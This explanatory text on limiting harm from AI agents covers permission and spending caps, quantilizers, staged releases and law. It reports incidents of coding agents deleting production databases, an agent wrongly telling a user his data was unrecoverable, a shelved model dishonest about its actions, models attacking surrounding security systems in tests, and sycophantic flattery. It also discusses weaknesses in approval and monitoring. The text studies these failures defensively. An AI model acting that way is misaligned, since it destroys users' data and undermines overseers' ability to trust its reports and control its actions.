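*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safeguards that developers put around agents. These include giving a tool only the permissions its task needs, restricting what each password or access token can do, running code in an isolated environment, setting budgets for money or computing, and letting people approve actions or take over. Each kind of limit reduces one factor in the harm product (cases per day × error rate × harm per error × days until stopped).

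| Limit | At the refund company | Term it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data and tools | The agent can change a complaint's status but can't close the customer's account | Harm per error |
| Cap on a single payment | No refund above $100 | Harm per error |
| Cap on total payments per day | The payment system stops at $50,000 | Cases per day |
| Reversible actions only | Customers can reopen a closed complaint for a year | Harm per error |
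| Human approval for named actions | Staff confirm any change to a customer's bank details | Error rate |
| Restricted places or tasks | The agent handles only late parcels in one country | Cases per day and error rate |
| Expiry date | Access ends after 30 days unless someone renews it | Days until stopped |

Two of these limits still depend on people noticing a problem. A reversible action gets undone only if somebody objects in time, and approval helps only if the reviewer recognises a bad request. The other limits work without anyone's attention, provided the company set them correctly.

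### Caps per copy and shared caps

Suppose the refund company runs 5,000 copies of its agent, and each may pay up to $200 a day in refunds for late parcels, which is five refunds of $40. On an ordinary day, the copies together pay 750 refunds, worth $30,000. The company instructed them to refund any customer whose parcel arrives late. It meant days late but didn't write that down. Then a storm delays nearly every parcel by an hour, and so many customers claim refunds that every copy reaches its daily limit. No copy exceeds its limit, but together they pay out $1,000,000.

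A shared cap of $50,000 would stop them after 1,250 payments. The company can't get the same protection by tightening the individual caps, because $50,000 divided among 5,000 copies is $10 each, too little for a single refund. An individual cap has to leave room for a copy that receives several valid claims in one day. Across all the copies, these differences mostly cancel out. If valid claims arrive independently, the daily total typically varies by only about 27 payments, so a cap of 1,250 would almost never block valid payments on an ordinary day. Claims with a common cause, such as the storm, make the total vary much more, for the same reason that correlated copies have a larger variance.

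The individual caps are still useful. With a shared cap alone, one malfunctioning copy could use up the whole day's budget and leave nothing for valid claims. With both caps, it can take at most $200, or 0.4% of the budget.

A shared cap also needs a single record of the money left. If 5,000 copies check the balance at the same moment, each may find $40 remaining and pay it, for a total of $200,000. The payment system has to deduct each refund from the balance before it sends the money. When the balance runs out, later claims should go to staff, who will quickly notice something unusual.

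Individual caps fail if the copies all log in to the payment system with the same credentials (the passwords or tokens that give a program access to another system), because the payment system can't distinguish between them. Similarly, the company may restrict one copy to complaints from Belgium, but if that copy can delete a shared database table that holds every country's complaints, its blast radius includes every country.

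### Three incidents with coding agents

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent in a 12-day coding experiment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this should never have been possible, according to NDTV. The agent was meant to develop software, but it could also change the production database, which holds a service's real data. Replit later began automatically separating development work from the production database.

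Masad also acknowledged the frustration over the "code freeze", a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. A freeze that exists only as an instruction depends on the model to obey it, so it isn't a permission limit.

The agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025) he recovered it by hand. Replit improved its system for restoring data and began building a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. That mode and the separate databases would have prevented the deletion regardless of why the agent attempted it.

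A larger loss followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used a single command to delete the whole production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where engineers test software before release.

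The agent used a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. Heise's *AI agent deletes data* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the cloud provider, Railway, gave no warning that the same token could also delete stored data. He added that PocketOS would never have kept the token if it had known this. The last available backup was three months old.

Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware reports that the company also widened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. That is ample time to reverse a deletion when a service has visibly stopped working, but such a delay would do little for a customer who takes two weeks to discover that the refund agent has closed a complaint without paying.

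Amazon disputes the cause of the third incident, an interruption to its cloud service AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and re-create a software environment. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers wanted 80% weekly use of the tool. According to TechTarget, the newspaper's anonymous sources at Amazon blamed Kiro and another assistant, Amazon Q, for at least two outages.

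Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

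These accounts conflict over the number of outages, but they disagree less about the cause than they seem to. A role with excessive permissions explains how a tool could do the damage, but a bad decision by the tool could still have caused it. Amazon's explanation is about permissions, and one of its remedies was to require a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems.

In each incident, narrower permissions would have prevented the damage even if nobody had predicted the agent's mistake. We can't tell from these incidents how often agents cause such damage, because companies rarely publicise the cases in which a limit worked. It is also unclear whether the incidents were caused by specification errors, because the published accounts don't establish why the agents acted as they did.

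### How often do people catch a dangerous request?

Amazon's remedy and Kiro's default setting both rely on a person to approve risky actions. The best measurements of how well this works come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code traditionally asked before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

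Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

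An automated check, in which another model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. People rejected only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding human review would have raised detection only to 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people too.

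Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful than engineers working on their own systems. But even if real engineers caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half. At the measured rate, human approval reduces the error rate in the harm calculation by about a seventh.

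The automated check did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 commands from real sessions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

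People may pay more attention when an agent asks fewer and larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Someone who rejects a plan has usually read it, though many probably just want something done differently and don't think the plan is dangerous.

Whether approval is practical also depends on volume. If the refund company's staff spent 30 seconds approving each of a million complaints a day, the work would take more than 8,000 hours a day. Approving only changes of bank details, perhaps 500 a day, would take about four hours. Waymo has had trouble with volume, during the San Francisco blackout, and with accuracy, when an assistant misjudged a school bus's signals.

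### What limits cost in usefulness

Users who find limits inconvenient often remove them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on its approval step should therefore check how many of its employees still use it.

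The evidence on lost output is weaker. Among business customers who adopted the automated check, those using it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). This suggests that constant approval reduces output, but Anthropic didn't assign people to the two modes at random, and busy programmers may be more likely to choose the faster one. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

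The automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. Claude usually finds another way to continue after a block, so the inconvenience seems small. Isolating the agent completely offers stronger protection. Anthropic describes its isolated environment as safe but laborious, because engineers have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

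Companies can keep an agent useful by strictly limiting only the actions it seldom needs. PocketOS's agent would have been just as useful without the ability to delete the production database. Preventing a refund agent from issuing refunds would also be safe, but it would make the agent useless to the company.

### Quantilizers: a limit on unusual behaviour

The limits so far require someone to name a resource or an action in advance. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) instead limits how far an agent can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Its designers start with a trusted distribution D, which gives each action a probability, perhaps based on how often experienced staff take it. They rank the actions by the agent's score, which may contain a specification error. The agent then picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of D.

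With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the top tenth. Within that tenth, actions keep their relative frequencies, so each becomes ten times as likely as before, and all the others drop to zero. (An action on the boundary may fall in between.) If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

For any cost c(a) that is never negative, this gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

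The agent's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted behaviour, even if nobody knows what the cost is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the same limits of 10 times the cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose staff mistakenly erase a customer's purchase history in one of every 100,000 complaints, and each erasure causes $1,000 of harm. Suppose also that the faulty score rates erasure highest, because customers without a history can't prove a claim. The expected harm is then as follows.

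| Who decides | Frequency of the erasure | Expected harm per complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1 in 100,000 | $0.01 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most $0.10 |
| Agent that maximises the score | every time | $1,000 |

Quantilizing achieves the highest score of any strategy with the same limit on expected harm. A common alternative is to maximise the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, but *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent that does this tends to settle on one action. If that action has a large hidden harm, the agent causes it every time.

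The bound covers harm that the agent does, but not unscored benefits that it stops providing. If staff often calm angry customers with a phone call and the score doesn't count those calls, a quantilizer may drop them. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a useful guarantee requires an upper limit on unscored benefits. If unscored gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted behaviour has a guarantee.

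Carey also tested the method on three video games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot earned points for leaning forward instead of moving forward, and an agent trained to maximise its score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than score-maximising agents in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. With only five runs of each method, these results support quantilizing over unrestricted maximising, but give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

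### Repeated steps and many copies

MIRI's summary warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The reason is that the factor 1/q can apply again at every step. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, the probability of a particular sequence of actions satisfies

Q(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ D(a₁, …, a_T)/q^T.

Suppose a disaster takes three steps: finding a token, opening the storage system and deleting the data. If trusted engineers would do all three once in a million tasks, an agent with q = 0.1 at each step might do so once in a thousand. To limit the overall increase in risk to tenfold over 20 steps, each step would need q = 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.89. The agent would then exclude only the worst 11% of actions at each step and behave much like the engineers it imitates.

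Carey avoids the repeated factor by ranking complete ways of playing a game, so the selection happens only once. This keeps the bound at 1/q but requires many examples of complete tasks. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it relies on the assumption that costs are independent. Deleting a backup violates that assumption because it makes deleting the database later much more harmful.

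The bound can also fail to protect a company when many copies make the same rare choice. Suppose the refund company sends 5,000 replacement parcels a day, and staff send 1% of them, or 50, through a small courier that can carry 200 a day. The courier scores well because it is cheap. Copies with q = 0.1 could use it up to ten times as often, sending 500 parcels a day and overwhelming it. Each choice respects the limit on probability, but the harm depends on all the choices together. If the company treats the 5,000 choices as one joint action, the bound becomes a factor of 10^5,000, which is too large to be useful. A shared cap of 200 parcels a day would prevent the overload.

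A developer also seldom knows the trusted distribution exactly, and usually has a model that imitates it. If staff never take a certain action but the imitating model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it 1 time in 100. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses the same problem for agents penalised for departing from a learned imitation. It proposes an imitator that asks for help when unsure what the trusted person would do. The agent must then sometimes refuse to act, and the people who answer its questions may tire of them as quickly as Claude Code's users did.

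### Harm that stays within the limits

A cap stops an error only if the error makes the capped quantity unusually large. The refund agent's original mistake, 500 wrongful closures a day, pays out no money, so a spending cap wouldn't stop it. A cap on closures wouldn't help much either, because 500 more would be a small addition to the hundreds of thousands that the agent closes every day.

The cap can also be a specification error. Suppose a courier loses a truckload of parcels and 3,000 customers make valid claims on the same day. The shared cap covers 1,250 of them. If the agent must eventually close every complaint and cannot pass any to staff, it can satisfy its rule by closing the other 1,750 without paying. The cap would then have raised that day's wrongful closures from 500 to 2,250. Before setting a cap, the company needs to decide what the agent should do once the cap is reached.

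A permission limit could prevent the original error by letting the agent pay a refund or pass a complaint to staff, but not close a complaint without paying. Staff would then have to read every complaint that now ends without payment. If there are 300,000 of these a day, reading them at two minutes each and $20 an hour would cost $200,000 a day and prevent $20,000 of unpaid refunds. Reading a random sample would be a better use of staff time. If each wrongful closure did $1,000 of harm instead of $40, the limit would be worth its cost.

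Most permission limits do not prevent harm from advice and flattery, because the user is the one who acts. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 could praise a bad business idea without access to the user's bank account, and the user could then invest their own money in it. Restricting the topics a chatbot discusses or the length of its conversations reduces the number of such cases but does little to reduce the harm from each one.

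A quantilizer wouldn't help much with flattery either, because it only protects against harmful behaviour that is rare in the trusted distribution. If a model already flatters users in 20% of its ordinary answers, a quantilizer that can make any behaviour up to ten times as likely could flatter them in every answer.

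## What do developers' staged releases of AI models test?

AI developers use "staged" and "phased" for two different practices. One is the random canary, in which randomly chosen users get the new version first. The other is selected access, in which the developer first gives a model to organisations it has vetted, mainly to keep it away from people who would misuse it. Both reduce the blast radius, but the users in a selected release are not a sample of the public.

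### What each practice can reveal

Suppose the refund company first offers its agent only to business customers, because it trusts them not to make false claims. The agent's error rate depends on the kind of complaint, and businesses complain about different things than the general public does.

| Kind of complaint | Wrongful closures per 10,000 | Share among all customers | Share among businesses |
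|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 2 | 60% | 90% |
| Damaged goods | 8 | 35% | 10% |
| Disputed subscription | 20 | 5% | 0% |

Let pₖ be the error rate for complaints of kind k, wₖ their share among all customers and sₖ their share among businesses. A random canary estimates

Σ wₖpₖ = 5 per 10,000,

which is the rate the company will see at full release. The business release estimates

Σ sₖpₖ = 2.6 per 10,000.

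The company can partly correct for this by weighting the rates it measured for late parcels and damaged goods by the public's shares. Those two kinds account for 4 of the 5 wrongful closures. The company can't correct for disputed subscriptions, because no business had one, and adding more businesses of the same sort wouldn't help.

But selected users may be better at noticing errors. Suppose the businesses' accountants recognise nine in ten wrongful closures, while ordinary customers recognise one in ten. The company then needs 60,000 complaints from a random canary, but only about 13,000 from businesses, for a 95% chance that somebody recognises at least one wrongful closure. Selected access can therefore reveal an error sooner, while giving too low an estimate of how common it is.

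A canary release to randomly chosen accounts is weak protection against misuse. If it includes 1% of accounts, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting the new version on at least one of them. Vetting the first users keeps most such people out, but it does nothing to prevent specification errors, which can occur without a malicious user.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In an early and much-discussed staged release, OpenAI staged the size of its language model GPT-2 rather than the number of users. It released four sizes over nine months in 2019, from the smallest to the largest, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses GPT-2 as its main example of a gradual release.

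Each stage therefore provided evidence about a smaller model than the one OpenAI released next. If a larger model behaves differently, the earlier stages can miss its errors no matter how many people take part. The months between stages were still useful for watching how people misused the smaller versions. According to Solaiman, such stages have no standard length, and substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

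### Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon in 2026

By 2026, developers' main stated reason for restricting early access was that models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The three releases below went first to selected organisations.

| Model | Who got access first | Stated reason | Time until the next stage | Published condition for expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations | Let defenders repair critical software first | 8 weeks | "Highly robust safeguards" for general access, with no measure |
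| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | A limited set of organisations | Prevent misuse in cyberattacks | Days, for paying users | None with a number |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, September) | Vetted cyber defenders | Give defenders a head start | No date at launch | None with a number |

Anthropic announced the first of these on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and some had already used the model, Mythos Preview, for several weeks. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It intended to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

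On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible for protection, but it makes the group far from a random sample. Anthropic also declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't easily check how their use of the model compares with the public's.

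Anthropic said general access required safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It didn't say what test would show that the safeguards were good enough. Its solution was to split later models into two products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, while Fable is for wider release.

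Because of this split, vetted partners who use Mythos don't encounter all the restrictions that ordinary users will. If a safeguard follows its rule correctly and blocks a harmless biology question, the partners may never see the error. The safeguards' effect seems small on average. On one test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. But the effect could still be large for the few people whose work resembles what the safeguards block.

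OpenAI released Astra on two tracks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company said the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It would therefore give the advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. It released the rest of the model much faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release to a limited set of organisations that day, and to all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies these organisations as members of OpenAI's Daybreak access programme. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*, reports that the design company Canva also had access before the launch.

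A stage of a few days can catch crashes and obvious misbehaviour, but not harm that takes weeks to appear.

Astra's monitors check its reasoning and actions, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI did predict one kind of error, warning that the monitors would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it eventually wanted. OpenAI could measure this error with a random canary, by assigning users at random to a stricter or looser monitor setting and comparing how much legitimate work each setting interrupts. Security specialists would be poor subjects for that comparison, because their ordinary work looks more like an attack than an accountant's does.

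OpenAI also tested directly for unintended outcomes, using an internal set of difficult business tasks in which a model might delete data or share a dashboard too widely. At launch, it reported that Astra produced such outcomes 89% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a customer can't work out from a relative improvement on hard cases how many to expect in a normal month. OpenAI lets organisations decide how broadly to deploy Astra, so a careful customer could run its own canary among its staff.

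Google announced Argon on 30 September. It gave a version without cyber guardrails to its internal teams and to defenders in its Fairwind Program (Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). Paid developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the high-priority defenders. Participants may give access only to approved teams and may not share or resell it, and Google had set no date for a public release (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). In July, Google had similarly restricted a smaller security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners because attackers could use it too (Google DeepMind, 2026).

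Help Net Security reports that Google was still adjusting Argon's guardrails with feedback from early testers, so these stages produce information. The three developers may well use gate metrics internally, but none announced one, so outsiders can't tell whether a model moved to its next stage because the evidence was good or because the planned date had arrived.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, which never reached a first stage

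In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes acted without the user's permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had also suspended training of its most powerful models after an incident with a different model.

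This decision came before any public stage, so OpenAI noticed the errors before any users were exposed to the model. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, which it made after its A/B test had favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

An agent's dishonesty about its actions is a particularly good reason to stop before a canary release, because it can corrupt the release's measurements. If the refund agent records refunds it never paid, the company's figures will improve. In an internal test, engineers can compare the agent's account with a complete log of its actions.

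One shelved model is little evidence of how many unsafe models pass the tests. Tests that catch 30% of unsafe models and tests that catch 90% could both have caught this one, and telling them apart requires knowing about the unsafe models that passed. Jain's description also gives no threshold, so it is unclear by how much GPT-6.1 failed or the released Astra passed. And since the public never used GPT-6.1, nobody knows how much harm it would have done.

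The tests that the released Astra passed have a similar gap. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none (OpenAI). OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3% under the rule of three.

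### What do experts think of staged deployment?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed specialists on 27 measures for reducing the risks of large AI models. One measure was to release a model to few users and for few applications at first, then expand access as monitoring increased confidence in its safety. Of the 303 people invited, 76 completed the survey. They rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each participant also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

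Staged deployment wasn't among the eight measures that did best on both tests. Those included the following.

| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing | 63–83% |

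The omission is weak evidence against staging. The participants gave opinions, not measured results, and were told by Uuk and colleagues to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised. Only 7.9% worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so few had probably run a rollout themselves. A measure can also miss a top-ten list because others seem more urgent.

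The written comments are more informative than the ranking. Supporters said that staging lets a developer observe real effects on a small scale, find unforeseen risks and adapt its safeguards in time. Several added that staging is common practice in other industries. Critics objected that some risks emerge only at larger scale or with more varied users. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars overwhelmed its staff with requests, which is good evidence for this objection.

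Another objection was that bad actors can wait for the full release. This is a serious problem if nothing changes in the meantime, but selected access gives defenders time to fix flaws. Anthropic said that Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. If defenders fixed 100 a day, they would fix 5,600 of those 10,000 in eight weeks, leaving 4,400 open to an attacker who waited. The delay helps only to the extent that people install the repairs before the full release. The objection doesn't apply to staging as a way to find specification errors, because ordinary users don't hold back during the early stages.

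One participant feared that a staged release could create false assurance if it missed a major risk. The release to business customers, for example, would miss errors in disputed subscriptions. A developer can reduce this danger by stating which users and tasks a stage left out. Another participant worried that restricting early access creates inequality. This concern matters more when the developer selects the early users than when it chooses them by lottery.

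Several participants in the survey by Uuk and colleagues also suggested A/B testing models in active use, as social media companies do with recommendation systems. This would provide the random comparison that is missing when developers select who gets access, though it would still depend on choosing a sound metric.

### Why published weights cannot be rolled back

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, every user depends on those servers, so the developer can replace the model or cut off access. In 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government ordered all access suspended (Anthropic). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

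Downloaded weights are files on other people's computers, so the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the old copies and may not know who has them. Solaiman points out that people can also pass weights to unauthorised users and more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls how many days pass before someone stops the system. Suppose 10,000 companies download a refund agent and each uses it to handle 2,000 complaints a day, so the error wrongs one customer per company per day. The developer publishes a correction, and 95% of the companies install it within a month. The other 500 companies together wrong 500 customers a day as long as they keep the old version.

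The staging proposal in the expert survey therefore requires the developer to provide access through its own servers before publishing any weights. This stage is worthwhile because the developer can still withdraw the model. But the developer learns less from it about what will happen once the weights are published, when users can retrain the model and remove its filters. A leak can also end the stage early. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later (Solaiman).

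### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations fall into this category. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure but doesn't require it for every model. A developer might admit only vetted users at first, expand access according to what monitoring finds, or initially withhold the model's weights.

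Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner after a death. These duties probably wouldn't cover the refund agent, since the Act doesn't list handling consumer refunds as a high-risk use. Even for a listed system, a serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Unpaid $40 refunds would hardly count, even at 500 a day.

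Under US law, a vehicle manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify the regulator, NHTSA, within five working days, inform the owners and provide a free remedy. Waymo's recalls followed this procedure. The manufacturer has to offer the remedy for every affected vehicle, which makes it harder to keep a control group of vehicles without the fix.

None of these rules contains a general requirement for a control group or a fixed limit on the number of copies running at once. Scale is one factor in determining which models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Passing that number can bring a developer more duties, but the Act doesn't require it to stop adding users. Article 60 comes closer to limiting deployment scope. It covers tests of certain high-risk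 systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. It limits each test to six months, with one possible extension of another six, but sets no standard number of copies.
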